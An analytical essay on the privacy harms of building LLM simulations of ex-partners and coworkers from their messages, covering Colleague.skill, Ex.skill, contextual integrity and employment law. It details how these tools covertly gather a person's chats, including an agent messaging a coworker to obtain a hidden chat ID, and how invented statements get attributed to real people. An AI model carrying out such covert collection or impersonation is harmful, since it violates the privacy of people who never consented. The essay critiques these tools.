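# Privacy Harms from Simulating Private Individuals with Their Personal Data

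## Simulating a private person: who is involved and what privacy protects

A simulation of a person is a language model set up to answer as that person would. Someone gives the model material such as the person's messages, posts or recordings, and the model writes new replies in the person's manner. Other software can present these replies as a cloned voice or a moving image. Developers offer such simulations as stand-ins for business meetings, tutors and company for the bereaved. People also privately build simulations of ex-partners, coworkers or strangers who have not agreed and may never find out.

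In an ordinary case, a user exports two years of chats with an ex-partner, uploads the file to a chatbot and asks it to reply as the ex. The user may want comfort, practice for a hard conversation, or an explanation that the ex never gave. This takes little skill because WhatsApp has an export function and an open-source tool called Ex.skill packages most of the remaining steps. The ex wrote perhaps half of the file but is not told about its new use.

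### The four parties

The user knows the most, because they lived through the relationship and can tell a joke in the chats from a threat. They also decide what goes into the model, what to ask it and who sees the answers. The simulated person, here the ex, knows what they wrote and to whom, but does not know that the simulation exists, so they cannot object to it or correct it. The provider, the company that runs the model, holds the upload and the transcript but cannot tell from either whether the ex agreed. It decides how long to keep them, whether to train on them and which requests its model will refuse. There may also be an audience, such as a friend, a new partner or a lawyer to whom the user shows the replies. These people usually cannot tell which lines the ex wrote and which the model invented.

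Any control the provider offers goes to the user. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed the terms of the large chatbot companies in autumn 2025 and found that even the user's control was limited. Some companies could train on a whole conversation if the user gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if the user had opted out of training, and a US court had ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that its users had deleted. Terms like these change often, but under any version the settings belong to the account holder, so the ex has no control over them.

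The gap became more visible in August 2026, when OpenAI shipped a plugin that lets ChatGPT search, summarize and send a Mac owner's Apple Messages. *ChatGPT can now control iMessage, raising potential Apple privacy concerns* (Gurman) describes several opt-in screens, including one for Full Disk Access, all answered by the Mac's owner. Nobody else in the conversations has to approve anything, *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) reports. OpenAI replied that the plugin runs locally by default, builds no index and reads messages only when a request requires it. The security expert Paul Walsh compared the plugin to spyware because his correspondents would "never know that I have a third party inside that application". Dave Richardson of the security firm Lookout thought the word too strong, since spyware works without the user's permission and this feature needs it. Richardson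 is right about the user, but Walsh was objecting on behalf of the correspondents, whose permission is not required.

One person's messages can involve a great many correspondents. For *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), the lead author collected his messages from six platforms between 2013 and 2024 to build a simulation of himself. The archive held 434,085 messages, of which he had sent 38.9%, and involved 2,949 other people.

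### Three ways to build a simulation

The simplest method is to put the source material in the prompt, the text that the model processes before it replies. The user pastes or uploads the chats, adds an instruction to answer as the ex, and starts typing. At forty short messages a day, two years of chat come to roughly 300,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model that Wellyanto and colleagues used, already accepted a million. This method does not change the model. It leaves a text file and a transcript on the user's device, and on the provider's servers for as long as the provider keeps them.

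Retrieval suits larger archives. Software splits the archive into passages and stores each with a numerical code for its meaning, so it can find passages on similar subjects. Wellyanto and colleagues used passages of 500 tokens. When a new message arrived, their system used the current conversation as a search query and added the 50 closest passages to the prompt, along with a personality profile, a description of the author's writing style and a short autobiography. Old messages made up about 25,000 of the prompt's 31,000 tokens, and each call to the model cost 3.9 cents.

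This method leaves behind a searchable store that did not exist before. Someone who built it to simulate the ex can also use it to find every passage in which the ex mentioned a doctor. But they can also delete it. The researchers destroyed their processed messages and index when the study ended, so nobody, including them, can run the system again.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, here on the user's messages paired with the ex's replies. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it tends to produce the ex's replies. The user can delete the whole fine-tuned model but cannot remove a single thing the ex said in confidence. The model may also memorize the user's own messages, which serve as the input half of each pair and may mention a sister's illness or a friend's debts. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned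 Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested models for personal details that had appeared only in the input half of the training pairs, not in the text the models were learning to write, and found that the models had memorized some of them.

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, 2026) compared methods of simulating a person, using a volunteer's archive of more than ten years of private messages. Fine-tuning better captured the style of everyday chat, while retrieval and related memory methods did better on opinions and preferences, though no method fooled the volunteer's acquaintances. A builder who wants both strengths therefore has some reason to combine methods, which produces a searchable store of the messages and a model whose weights were altered by training on them.

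### What separates a simulation from a record, a deepfake or a griefbot

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm call a wide class of such systems "digital duplicates", which they define as "partial, at least semi-autonomous, digital recreations of real people" (quoted in Kozlovski and Makhortykh, 2025, *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems*). Their semi-autonomy distinguishes them from older kinds of records. A stored chat log contains only what the ex wrote. A summary of the log adds someone's interpretation, but in the third person, and a reader can check it against the original. A simulation adds first-person sentences that the ex never wrote, in answer to questions the ex was never asked.

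A deepfake image or video is also fabricated, but it shows a scene that its maker chose, while the maker of a simulation does not know in advance what it will produce. People can combine the two techniques, for example by using a cloned face to deliver a simulation's replies.

Bots of dead people, often called griefbots or deadbots, use much the same technology but raise a different problem of consent. The person can no longer answer, so the debate is about what they wanted while alive and whether relatives may decide for them. A living ex can be asked for consent, but can also lose a job over a remark the bot invented, or find someone at the door who has spent the evening arguing with the bot.

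### Private individuals and public figures

A private individual is, roughly, someone who holds no role that entitles outsiders to know about them. But a role covers only part of a person's life. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of information technology, gives the example of voting, where citizens assume that officials do not know how they voted but expect to see how their elected representatives vote. A town councillor is therefore a public figure in the council chamber and a private person in messages to a spouse. A nurse whose video happens to reach two million viewers still holds no public office. Someone with 20,000 followers has chosen to be public about some subjects and may have kept silent on others for years.

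A person's fame does not settle whether others may simulate them. In 2016 Ricky Ma built a robot that looked like the actress Scarlett Johansson, and Kozlovski and Makhortykh recount the dispute that followed over whether she should have had a say. Classifying the information and the role in which the person gave it works better than sorting people into public and private.

### Contextual integrity

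That approach comes from the theory Nissenbaum (2004) developed in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to explain how surveillance in public places could violate privacy, even though anyone can see what happens there. She argued that every social setting has norms about which information may pass to whom, and that privacy means following those norms rather than keeping information secret. A patient who tells a doctor about a symptom loses no privacy, and neither does a tenant who shows a landlord proof of income.

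Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, specifies five elements of any such flow of information: the sender, the recipient, the subject (whom the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which it is shared). Consent is one possible term, and others include confidentiality, reciprocity, sale and legal compulsion. A description of a flow is incomplete if it omits any of the five elements, and changing just one can breach the norm.

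Intimate relationships have fairly clear norms. In Diamantis's example from *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, married partners expect openness with each other and confidentiality towards everyone else. The elements apply to the ex-partner's chats as follows.

| Element | Chat during the relationship | Upload to the provider | Reply from the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The ex | The user | The model, which the provider runs |
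| Recipient | The user | The provider | The user and any audience |
| Subject | The ex, the user, people they mention | The same people | The ex, and anyone the reply mentions |
| Type of information | Affection, quarrels, health, family news | The same messages, gathered in one file | New statements in the ex's voice |
| Terms of transmission | Mutual openness, confidence towards outsiders | Terms of service that the user accepted | None that the ex knows of |

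The upload changes the sender, the recipient and the terms. It also ends the reciprocity of the original exchange, in which each partner disclosed things and could see how the other reacted. The ex could have foreseen that the user would reread the messages and perhaps show a few to a friend.

A breach of this kind may still be justified. Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favor of existing norms, then weighs the new practice against them by the interests of those affected, broader values such as autonomy and fairness, and the purposes of the setting. She argues that patients who fear exposure will lie to their doctors, which harms medicine as well as the patients. The same reasoning applies to couples. People who expect that anything they write to a partner may one day be used to simulate them have a reason to write less, and candor is a large part of the relationship's purpose. The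 user's interest in comfort or understanding counts in favor of the simulation, but the user could often pursue it by other means.

Critics doubt that such weighing gives a definite result. As Diamantis describes the method, one looks for an older practice that resembles the new technology and borrows its norms. The user will say that the simulation resembles rereading old letters, while the ex might say that it resembles giving the letters to a stranger and paying the stranger to write more. Diamantis expects that the party with more money and experience would usually win this argument in court, and in the ex-partner case the ex does not even know there is anything to argue about. The objection is stronger against the weighing than against the comparison in the table, because the recipient and the terms have changed whichever older practice one picks.

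Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* that developers used to build a system for one application and could fit its privacy rules to that setting. A general-purpose chatbot now takes grammar questions and medical records through the same text box, so its provider is a recipient without a settled role. The researchers also examined 11 privacy tools for chatbot users, all meant for general use. Such tools protect a user's query from the provider. A tool that masked every name in the chats would hide those names from the provider, but the user could still talk to the same imitation of the ex.

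### Moving data, producing claims, using the result

The ex-partner example involves three separate wrongs that discussions of privacy often conflate. One is sharing the data with a company, which may keep, leak or train on what the couple told each other in confidence. Technical research has concentrated on this wrong. Mireshghallah and Li analyzed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorized training data or with cryptographic protection of chats. Less than 8% dealt with inferring personal traits, leaks through AI agents or compiling scattered facts.

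Producing new claims about a person can do harm even if no data moves. Suppose the user runs an open model on a laptop with no internet connection and asks the simulated ex, "Were you seeing someone else in March?" The model will probably answer. Nissenbaum discusses a related problem she calls the data food chain, in which analysts derive more revealing facts from less revealing ones, as the retailer Target did when it worked out from purchases which customers were pregnant. She argues that permission to hold purchase records does not include permission to hold information about a pregnancy inferred from them. By the same logic, receiving the ex's messages does not entitle the user to everything a model can extract from them. A simulation is in one respect worse than Target's analysis, which was at least meant to find a fact. The reply about March reads like a confession whether it is a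 sound inference or pure invention.

The remaining wrong is in what someone does with the output. The user might send the reply to mutual friends, turn up at the ex's workplace because of it, or test forty versions of an apology on the simulation to find the one that works. The five elements capture this poorly because, when the user keeps everything on the laptop, the sender and recipient are the same person and no information has passed to anybody. Nissenbaum reports that her collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add use as a sixth element, and that she is increasingly persuaded. Her reason is corporate takeovers, in which a buyer acquires data that the seller could not lawfully have sent it. Private simulation is a smaller-scale reason to add the same element. It is also the kind of simulation that data protection law is most likely to exempt, as household activity.

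Kozlovski and Makhortykh raise the question of whether such private use needs the ex's consent, but leave it open. The principle they apply, from Danaher and Nyholm, does not settle it. Under that principle, a duplicate is permissible if the person gave informed consent, the duplicate has some positive value, third parties know what they are dealing with, its makers have reduced the risks, and the occasion does not call for the real person. These conditions are jointly sufficient, so a simulation built without consent is not guaranteed to be permissible, but the principle does not make it wrong. Showing that it is wrong requires pointing to what it does to the ex.

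## Coworkers: Colleague.skill and the reuse of work messages

Simulating someone from their messages is probably easiest to defend at work, because an employer has a better claim to an employee's messages than a user has to an ex-partner's. The employee wrote many of them on company time and in company software to do the company's work, and whoever takes over the job may need the information in them.

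Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote Colleague.skill in four hours. The tool turns a coworker's chats, emails and documents into instructions for an AI agent (a model that can operate software, for example to edit files). Zhou published it on March 30, 2026 on GitHub, where developers share code. Five days later it had more than 10,000 stars, GitHub's bookmarks, according to City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* (2026).

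Zhou has given two accounts of his motives. In Hou (2026), *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics*, he says he wanted to keep the knowledge a team loses when someone leaves. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is workflow distillation*, he told the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily that the project began as a stunt, prompted by layoffs and by companies asking employees to automate themselves. The early project page, which Zhou wrote as titanwings (2026), *colleague.skill*, supports the second account. It offered ready-made labels for a coworker's character, including "blame-shifter", "office politician" and "passive-aggressive". Li Qiang, a vice-president of the recruitment site Zhaopin, told Chen Meiling (2026), in *AI replicas of workers spark debate on cyber immortality*, that a small number of companies had nonetheless adopted the tool to reduce disruption when staff leave.

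Other developers soon adapted the idea to bosses, academic supervisors and, with Ex.skill, former partners. Zhou also expanded his own project, which he now calls Distilly. Its current project page, Distilly's *colleague-skill* (2026), offers profiles of relatives, friends and public figures as well as coworkers. The project passed 20,000 stars on August 13.

### Building a coworker from messages

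A "skill" is a folder of plain-text instructions that an agent loads when a task needs them. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and other makers of coding agents adopted it. Colleague.skill has an existing model read the coworker's messages once and write a digest, which the agent consults from then on, so no model has to be trained.

*COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a technical report published in May 2026, describes a process that starts with a name and an optional profile. The tool's working instructions, which the skill registry ClawHub hosts as *colleague-skill*, use three prompts for this: an alias, a line about the job, and a line about personality. The job line can include gender, and the personality line can include a Myers-Briggs type, a zodiac sign and the user's impressions. The sample answer describes an "INTJ Capricorn" who shifts blame and reviews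 code strictly without explaining why. Only the alias is required, and a user with no files can build the simulated coworker from these lines.

The tool accepts email archives, PDFs, screenshots, pasted text and exports from several chat apps as source material. For Feishu, a Chinese workplace app known abroad as Lark, the user can enter a coworker's name and the software will collect their messages and documents, up to 1,000 and 20 respectively in the sample settings. It keeps only the coworker's own messages from group chats, but both sides of private chats so that the model can follow the conversation.

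Collecting private chats requires the user's own login and an identification number that Feishu does not list. Under the instructions, the agent can get this number by sending the coworker a message, such as "hello", and reading the number from Feishu's confirmation. A coworker who still has an account might therefore receive an unexplained greeting and no other sign that anything is happening. None of the five steps in the instructions has the user ask the coworker's permission.

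The model then analyzes everything twice. In one analysis, it looks for responsibilities, technical standards, routines and lessons from past work, and produces work.md. In the other, it looks for ways of speaking, deciding and dealing with people, converts the user's labels into rules of behavior, and produces persona.md. The user sees a short summary of each file and approves it or asks for changes. The software then combines both files into one skill and also makes work-only and persona-only versions, each with its own command. Further files record the sources, the version number and the agents that can run the skill.

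A demonstration on the April project page shows the combined version. The input is a rank and job title at ByteDance, a personality type, a corporate style and the label "blame-shifter". Asked to review a design, the simulated engineer complains that nobody has explained the context, then spots an inefficient database query and prescribes a standard format. Asked whether he introduced a certain bug, he replies "Does the timeline match?" and points to other people's changes. The listed input includes no message in which a real engineer avoided responsibility. The model generated the evasive reply from the label the user typed, yet it sounds like a quotation.

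### "He would not say that"

Zhou and colleagues expect the first version to contain mistakes, so the user can correct it in ordinary language. Suppose the simulated engineer apologizes for a late delivery and the user objects, "he would not say that". The software decides whether the objection concerns work or behavior. A correction about work replaces the section of work.md with the same heading, or goes at the end if no heading matches. A correction about behavior becomes a record of the scene (a late delivery), the wrong answer (the apology) and the correct answer (perhaps an excuse). The software archives the old version, adds the record and regenerates the package, so the simulated engineer makes excuses from then on. The user can return to an earlier version at any time.

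The real engineer may have apologized for late work many times, to other people. Nothing in the loop would reveal that, because the only standard for a correction is the user's opinion of him. Zhou and colleagues warn that corrections can "encode editor bias or make contested traces appear more settled than they are". Repeated corrections can make the simulation more convincing to the user without making it more accurate. If the user is a rival or a resentful subordinate, the finished skill may be a caricature of the engineer that carries his name.

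Qian and Yu (2026), in *When workers become 'skills'*, raise the same worry about such systems in general, that other people may take the output as the view of the person simulated, who usually has little power to revise it. Revision would be easier with Colleague.skill because persona.md is plain text. The engineer could read it in a few minutes and delete what is false, which nobody can do with the weights of a fine-tuned model. But he would first have to learn that the file exists and then get the user to share it.

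### What Zhou and colleagues claim

On May 28, 2026, the project had about 18,500 stars, and its public gallery listed 215 skills from 165 contributors. Zhou and colleagues present these numbers as a sign of how widely the tool had spread, not of how well it works. The numbers also don't measure how many coworkers people have simulated, because the gallery includes public figures and most users would have no reason to publish a skill based on a colleague's private chats.

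Zhou and colleagues describe a skill as a set of editable files built from selected evidence. They do not claim that it faithfully reproduces a person or improves anyone's work, and they tested neither. They propose experiments they did not run, such as checking whether a skill catches the same faults in code as the expert it came from, and whether corrections fix one behavior while spoiling another. Zhou was less cautious in April, when he advertised a skill that "actually works like them". Distilly now states that the tool does not claim to clone anyone, though its demonstrations still include the blame-shifting engineer.

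The available evidence on how closely the tool imitates people comes from users' impressions. Amber Li, a 27-year-old tech worker in Shanghai, tried it on a former coworker and called it "surprisingly good", according to Nexairi Mentis, citing MIT Technology Review. She was presumably judging from memory, and the former coworker might have disagreed.

On privacy, Zhou and colleagues recommend that the people concerned take part, that users limit what they collect and how long they keep it, and that no one be required to use the tool. They leave questions of consent and lawful use to a separate review. Qu and Han report in *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* that Zhou also says the agent relies entirely on local processing to reduce the risk of leaks. The files are stored locally, but Claude Code, the agent for which he first wrote the tool, normally sends what it reads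 to a model on a remote server, so the coworker's messages can still leave the computer.

### The Shandong employee

In the best-known workplace simulation, a game media company in Shandong province kept an AI version of a human-resources specialist who had resigned. According to City News Service, the company built it from chat logs and work documents, and it answered routine questions, drafted invitations and made spreadsheets. It introduced itself to staff as the digital avatar of a former employee and offered to answer from "the documents I produced during my employment", as translated from Workers' Daily's *My Work Experience Was Developed Into a Skill Package*. A current employee found it "a bit dumb" and said it could follow only simple instructions.

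The specialist reportedly agreed to all this and thought it "kind of fun". The evidence for the agreement is thin. Hou attributes it to an anonymous source at the company, and The Jerusalem Post, which drew on the state-owned Securities Times, attributes it to a current employee who described the avatar as an internal test. The reports differ on whether the specialist is a man or a woman. They do not mention whether the company paid for the use, how long it may continue, or whether the specialist can have the avatar deleted.

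Even a signed agreement would cover only the specialist's own messages in the chat logs. People write to human resources about sick leave, pay and the conduct of their managers. They expect the person in that job, and perhaps a successor, to read their messages, but they don't expect a model to use them to answer anyone who opens a chat window. If the company's source material included such messages, the specialist had no authority to consent for the people who sent them.

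### Does separating work from personality answer the complaint?

Chinese lawyers who commented on the craze distinguished an employee's work from their personal qualities. Meng Zedong of Yingke Law Firm told Chen Meiling that design drawings and technical plans made for the job belong to the company, while ways of reasoning, communication habits and work experience belong to the employee's private sphere. The lawyer Yu Zehui applies a similar distinction to contracts in Luo, Tang and Han, *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry on Working*, arguing that a clause giving the company all "work products" does not by itself let it train AI on an employee's personality traits indefinitely.

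Colleague.skill appears to respect this line already, since it puts work in one file and personality in another. With the work-only command, a user can get a design checked for weak authentication, unvalidated input and exposed data without simulating an engineer who also answers questions about who caused a bug. Zhou and colleagues give this kind of review as their main example. If the company also removes the engineer's name, people are unlikely to mistake the output for something the engineer said. The separation therefore prevents much of the harm from invented statements.

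It does little about the collection of the messages. The model has to read the private chats, including the other person's half, before it can sort them into two files. Under the instructions, the collected messages are also stored in a folder on the same computer. Suppose the engineer once told a teammate that he would miss a deadline because of chemotherapy. A well-made work file would omit this, but the message would still be in the folder, and the model's provider would still have processed it.

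The default settings also weaken the separation. In the combined version, the instructions have the agent first consult the persona to decide its attitude, then do the task, keeping the coworker's style throughout. Zhou and colleagues describe the persona file as a limited set of behavioral constraints and rule out open-ended impersonation. But Distilly now bases every profile on the persona and adds a work file only for coworkers.

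Another difficulty is that the tool divides the engineer's material differently from the way the lawyers do. Its work file combines the company's written standards with the engineer's own rules of thumb and the lessons of his experience. In Meng's view, the rules of thumb and lessons belong to the engineer, so a company that used only the work file would still be taking something of his.

It is a stretch to call all of this private, however. Everyone whose code the engineer reviewed knows that he checks authentication first, and a junior colleague could learn the habit by watching him. His objection to a copy of it would be mainly about work and pay. ITWeb's *Did you just train your replacement?* describes a case in which South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal held that a person's skills are part of that person and not the employer's property. The article also notes that the rule is limited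 because judges developed it when employees took their know-how with them as memory. A rule that lets workers take their skills elsewhere does not settle whether the old employer may keep a copy.

A company that wants to preserve working knowledge can do so without imitating anyone. A software engineer at a cloud provider in Seattle told Luo and colleagues that his team had put its shared experience and security rules into skills that do the first check of new code. He described this as capturing the team's knowledge rather than a specific person. A team can write such a checklist together, without using private chats or a persona file, and each member can see what goes into it.

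### Anti-distillation tools

Workers who resisted mostly tried to protect their knowledge. Deng Xiaoxian, an AI product manager with a law degree, built an "anti-distillation" skill within days of Colleague.skill going viral. In engineering, "distillation" means transferring a large model's abilities to a smaller one, and Chinese users had begun applying the term to people. Deng told Hou that it was unfair to turn employees into files and keep them working for a company forever without pay.

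An employee gives the tool a document that the company has asked for. The tool rates how replaceable each passage would make the employee, replaces the valuable parts with correct but useless generalities, and produces a clean version for the company and a private backup. The developer's announcement, kokimemo's *Anti-distill Skill*, lists three strength settings, which keep roughly 80%, 60% or 40% of the core content. The weakest is for companies that read submissions closely, and the strongest is for those that only check that a document was submitted. Hou reports that when China Daily tested the tool on advice to open a feature article with a character in a specific scene, it changed the advice to say that an opening "can take different forms".

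Other tools followed with different aims. Luo and colleagues describe keep-a-hand.skill, which helps workers identify what judgment to withhold when they hand over standard procedures. ClawHub's *GhostShield* disguises a programmer's coding style, which comes closer to protecting a personal trait. Zhou's own gallery lists a template by moismin (2026), *本科生科研组反蒸馏.skill*, for undergraduates whose supervisors might try to distill them before they leave a research group.

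These tools work only on material that the employee can edit before handing it over. They cannot alter the years of chats already on the employer's servers, which are the material Colleague.skill was built to use. They also harm the employee's successor, who learns nothing from the diluted handbook.

Employees can withhold what they know without special software. Cullen and Li (2025) ran a large online survey experiment with full-time workers in the United States. Workers who learned that AI might replicate their expertise from workplace data shared less of it. An employer that tries to copy its staff's expertise may therefore end up with a poorer record of what they know.

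### Can an employee freely agree?

The simplest answer to all these complaints would be to ask for the employee's consent, but an employee may find it hard to refuse someone who decides on their pay, promotion and references. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the company Circle, had no superior asking him to take part. He trained an agent on his interviews, public writing and internal communications to help with drafts, then chose to let his more than 1,000 employees talk to it, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026).

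Shan Qidi, a lawyer at Zhejiang Kinding Law Firm, told Qu and Han that companies run a legal risk if they pressure workers into accepting the use of their workplace data, because the employment relationship is already unequal. Another lawyer, Song Xiaoran, thinks training AI on such data goes beyond normal personnel management and needs specific authorization. Wang Yegang, a law professor in Beijing, argues in Chen Meiling's article that companies generally have no right to require employees to train AI with their own skills.

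Some employers have given workers no choice. Workers' Daily describes a Beijing internet company that required everyone in its core departments to feed their work records to agents that could imitate how they work. In April 2026 Meta told its American employees that it would record their mouse clicks, keystrokes and screen content to train AI agents. Employees told Qu and Han that the software was already running when the notice arrived and that they could not opt out. Meta was not trying to imitate any named employee, so the risk of invented statements is smaller, but the consent problem is the same. *Training your replacement one keystroke at a time*, by labor law professor Valerio De Stefano, compares this to outsourcing, where employers ask workers to train the people who will take their jobs.

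Someone who has already resigned can refuse more easily than current staff, which makes the Shandong agreement more credible than one from a current employee. Its credibility also depends largely on when the company asked, because a specialist still waiting for a final payment or a reference has a reason to call the idea fun whatever they really think. Consent would mean more if the company asked after settling those matters, offered separate payment, showed the specialist the files and deleted them on request.

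In *The Law of Employee Distillation and Cloning*, the legal scholar Chen Yang calls existing law a "rights mirage", in which employees seem to have many protections but have little control. Privacy law covers only narrow kinds of intrusive collection, and data protection is uneven. Copyright and trade secret law often favor the employer. The right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their identity, rarely covers how an ordinary person works. Contract law treats the employee's signature as consent, even though the relationship is unequal.

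The Chinese lawyers are more optimistic than Chen about what the law provides. Wang lists rights to have the data deleted and the model destroyed, and to receive an apology and compensation. But Chen's less optimistic view seems right once an employee tries to use those rights, even in a country whose law looks protective. Luo and colleagues describe a former video editor, given the pseudonym Li Yao, who learned from old colleagues that her cloned voice was still appearing in the company's advertisements nearly a year after she resigned. She now spends her evenings scrolling through short videos to collect evidence, but new versions replace the ones that platforms remove. The public can at least hear a cloned voice, whereas a former employee whose review habits are reproduced in an internal tool has lost access to the company's systems and may never find out. Yu Zehui says that companies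 often will not admit whose data they used.

Chen proposes notice, meaningful consent or bargaining, limits on use, compensation and collective governance rather than a ban. Collective governance matters because one employee's free choice can hurt the others. In Cullen and Li's economic model, giving workers ownership of their own data stops them from withholding expertise. But each worker who sells makes it easier for the firm to do without the rest, which lowers what the others can demand and may leave all of them worse off. A human-resources specialist who licenses an avatar when leaving may thus weaken the position of a colleague who never agreed to it.

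## Ex-partners: Ex.skill and the reuse of intimate messages

Someone who simulates an ex-partner has a claim to the messages that no company has, because they wrote half of the conversation and lived through what it describes. However, they cannot argue, as an employer can, that they paid for the messages they reuse.

People were building simulated exes before Colleague.skill existed. Protothema's *After breakups, the brokenhearted are creating AI clones of their exes* reported the practice in February 2024. 404 Media's *This Chatbot Promises to Help You Get Over That Ex* describes a startup called Closure, which later offered chatbots that play someone who vanished without explanation, such as an ex, a former friend or a recruiter, and who now apologizes. Ex.skill, which developers adapted from Colleague.skill in April 2026, builds the character from a particular person's messages.

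### What goes into a simulated ex

Several related tools share the name Ex.skill. The most popular, by therealXiaomanChu, had 6,600 GitHub stars in August, according to Claude Marketplaces' *Create Ex* (2026). The page lists only 193 installations through one directory, but people can install the tool in other ways. In *China trend of AI replicas of exes sparks debates about emotional cheating*, Zhang (2026) reports that Zhou Tianyi cautioned people against using Colleague.skill to "copy" others. Yet Zhou also published a version of Ex.skill (summarized in SourcePulse's *ex-skill by titanwings*).

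In another version, *create-ex*, the agent asks for a nickname, a line about the relationship and a line about the ex's personality. The sample answers describe a clingy designer who brings up old arguments. The template records the ex as female whatever the user answers. The user can then supply exported WeChat chats, iMessages and texts, a folder of photos, exports from Instagram or Chinese social networks, or anything they can paste. If they supply nothing, the agent works from the user's description alone. The agent never asks whether the ex agreed or why the user wants the simulation.

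The rest of the process is the same as Colleague.skill's, including corrections, except that a file of shared memories replaces the file about work. The memory file contains a timeline of the relationship, the couple's routines, the ex's preferences and how they fought. SourcePulse's *ex-skill by therealXiaomanChu* lists five layers in that version's personality file: hard rules, identity, speaking style, emotional patterns and behavior in the relationship. Zhou's version has six, including one for conflict and boundaries and one for triggers and dealbreakers, which are among the most sensitive things a partner can know.

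When the user writes a message, the agent first checks the personality file to decide whether the ex would answer, and in what mood. It then looks up relevant memories and writes a reply in the ex's style. The hard rules override everything else. In therealXiaomanChu's version, one of them blocks sudden confessions or apologies that the source material does not support. This is a sensible precaution, since an apology is probably what many users most want to hear, and it is the opposite of what Closure offered.

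However, the rule catches only dramatic inventions. *Ex-Partner.skill*, the project page of a version by an account called T_T, shows a sample conversation in which the user asks about the couple's first date. The simulated ex replies that the pasta was terrible and that they noticed the user pretending to like it. The sample's listed input includes the length of the relationship, a personality type, a zodiac sign and a few habits, but nothing about a dinner. A real user could supply details of the dinner from the chats or from memory, but only the ex could say what they noticed that evening and never mentioned.

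ara.so's *ex-skill-distill*, a third-party guide to the tool, ranks late-night chats as the best source material, followed by records of fights and then everyday messages. If that is right, the messages that most improve the imitation are the ones the ex had most reason to think would go no further.

### A notice that nobody enforces

The page for Ex-Partner.skill describes the project as a means of reflection and healing, "Not for harassment, stalking, or privacy invasion." Gamereactor's *An AI tool allows users to recreate their exes* took the warning as a sign that the developers expected trouble. The software runs on the user's computer, so the developers never learn whom anyone simulates and cannot enforce the warning. They also released the code under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it with few conditions beyond attribution. The instructions for create-ex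 omit the warning. The guide from ara.so includes it and advises users who become too attached to the simulation to seek real support, but users have to recognize the attachment themselves.

The notice is hard to take literally. If uploading someone's intimate messages to an AI company without asking them counts as an invasion of privacy, the notice rules out the tool's ordinary use.

Sites that distribute skills run some checks. ClawHub's *Npy* listing offers a similar tool, which builds an AI boyfriend or girlfriend and can use chat logs to do it. ClawHub flagged the tool as suspicious but still offered the download, and its scan rated a component for decrypting WeChat data as consistent with the tool's stated purpose. Such security scans mainly protect the person who installs the software. Only the provider of the underlying model both processes the messages and can refuse to write the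 replies.

Deleting a simulation is easy, at least on the user's side. Ex-Partner.skill has a "let-go" command, described as a gentle alias for "delete". In create-ex, deletion removes the folder for that ex but leaves the original chat export, the temporary copy that the software makes elsewhere on the computer, and anything the provider has kept.

### What users say they gained

The users in Zhang's report were mostly positive. One said, "I can finally say the things I never got to say", and felt much better. Another realized after talking to the simulation that their former partner had been less ideal than they remembered. A woman who uploaded thousands of messages went through a second breakup, with the simulation, which she said helped her think about the relationship more rationally and move on. A man who posts as Bingtangcheng spent all night setting up a simulation of his ex-girlfriend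 that could answer inside WeChat, and when she "appeared" there he said the effort was worthwhile. Others found the setup too technical and paid 25 to 45 yuan (about $4 to $7) for help with installation.

These are a newspaper's brief accounts of a few people, without any follow-up. People who felt worse afterwards, or got bored, may have been less inclined to share their experience.

The gains also depended on the simulation to different degrees. A user who wants to say things left unsaid needs someone to address but may not need an answer. The user who became disillusioned relied on the simulation's answers, but a label the user chose may have shaped them, as a label did for the blame-shifting engineer. Ex.skill offers "silent treatment" as one such label, and the cold replies it produces may still help someone move on.

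Running the simulation in WeChat also makes its replies look less like software output than they would in a programmer's terminal window. They appear where the real ex's messages used to appear, and if the account uses her name and picture, a screenshot could pass for a real conversation.

Some critics in China called the practice emotional infidelity towards a new partner. Wanqiu, a marriage consultant in Guangdong, told Zhang that missing an ex is normal and is not cheating as long as it does not harm the current partner. She suggested that couples could use a digital ex to reflect on past problems. If the new partner joined in, however, they would see an imitation of how the ex behaved in private, and many exes would object to the new partner seeing this more than to anyone else seeing it.

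### The empty chair and stalled grief

Press accounts of the trend often compare it with the empty-chair technique. EBSCO's *Empty Chair technique* describes this as a Gestalt therapy exercise in which a patient expresses unresolved feelings to an empty chair that stands for an absent person. Highload's *Цифрові клони колишніх партнерів* and the Bengali-language newspaper Prothom Alo both make the comparison, but point out that a trained therapist guides the exercise towards a definite goal, whereas companies design chatbots to hold the user's attention.

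The point about attention applies better to commercial companion apps than to Ex.skill, which is free and comes with a farewell command. More importantly, the chair does not answer, so patients who imagine a reply know that they made it up. Ex.skill writes the reply for its users, with the ex's favorite expressions and spelling, so its source is much easier to forget.

Amy Sutton, a therapist at Freedom Counselling, thinks a breakup resembles a bereavement, but the loss is harder to accept because the other person is still alive and out of reach, often with questions left unanswered. Highload reports her view that a simulated ex can feed every stage of grief. It lets the user deny that the person has gone, gives them a target for their anger, and offers some contact when they are low. It also encourages a kind of bargaining, in which the user hopes that if they can repair the relationship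 with the simulation, they might be able to repair it in real life.

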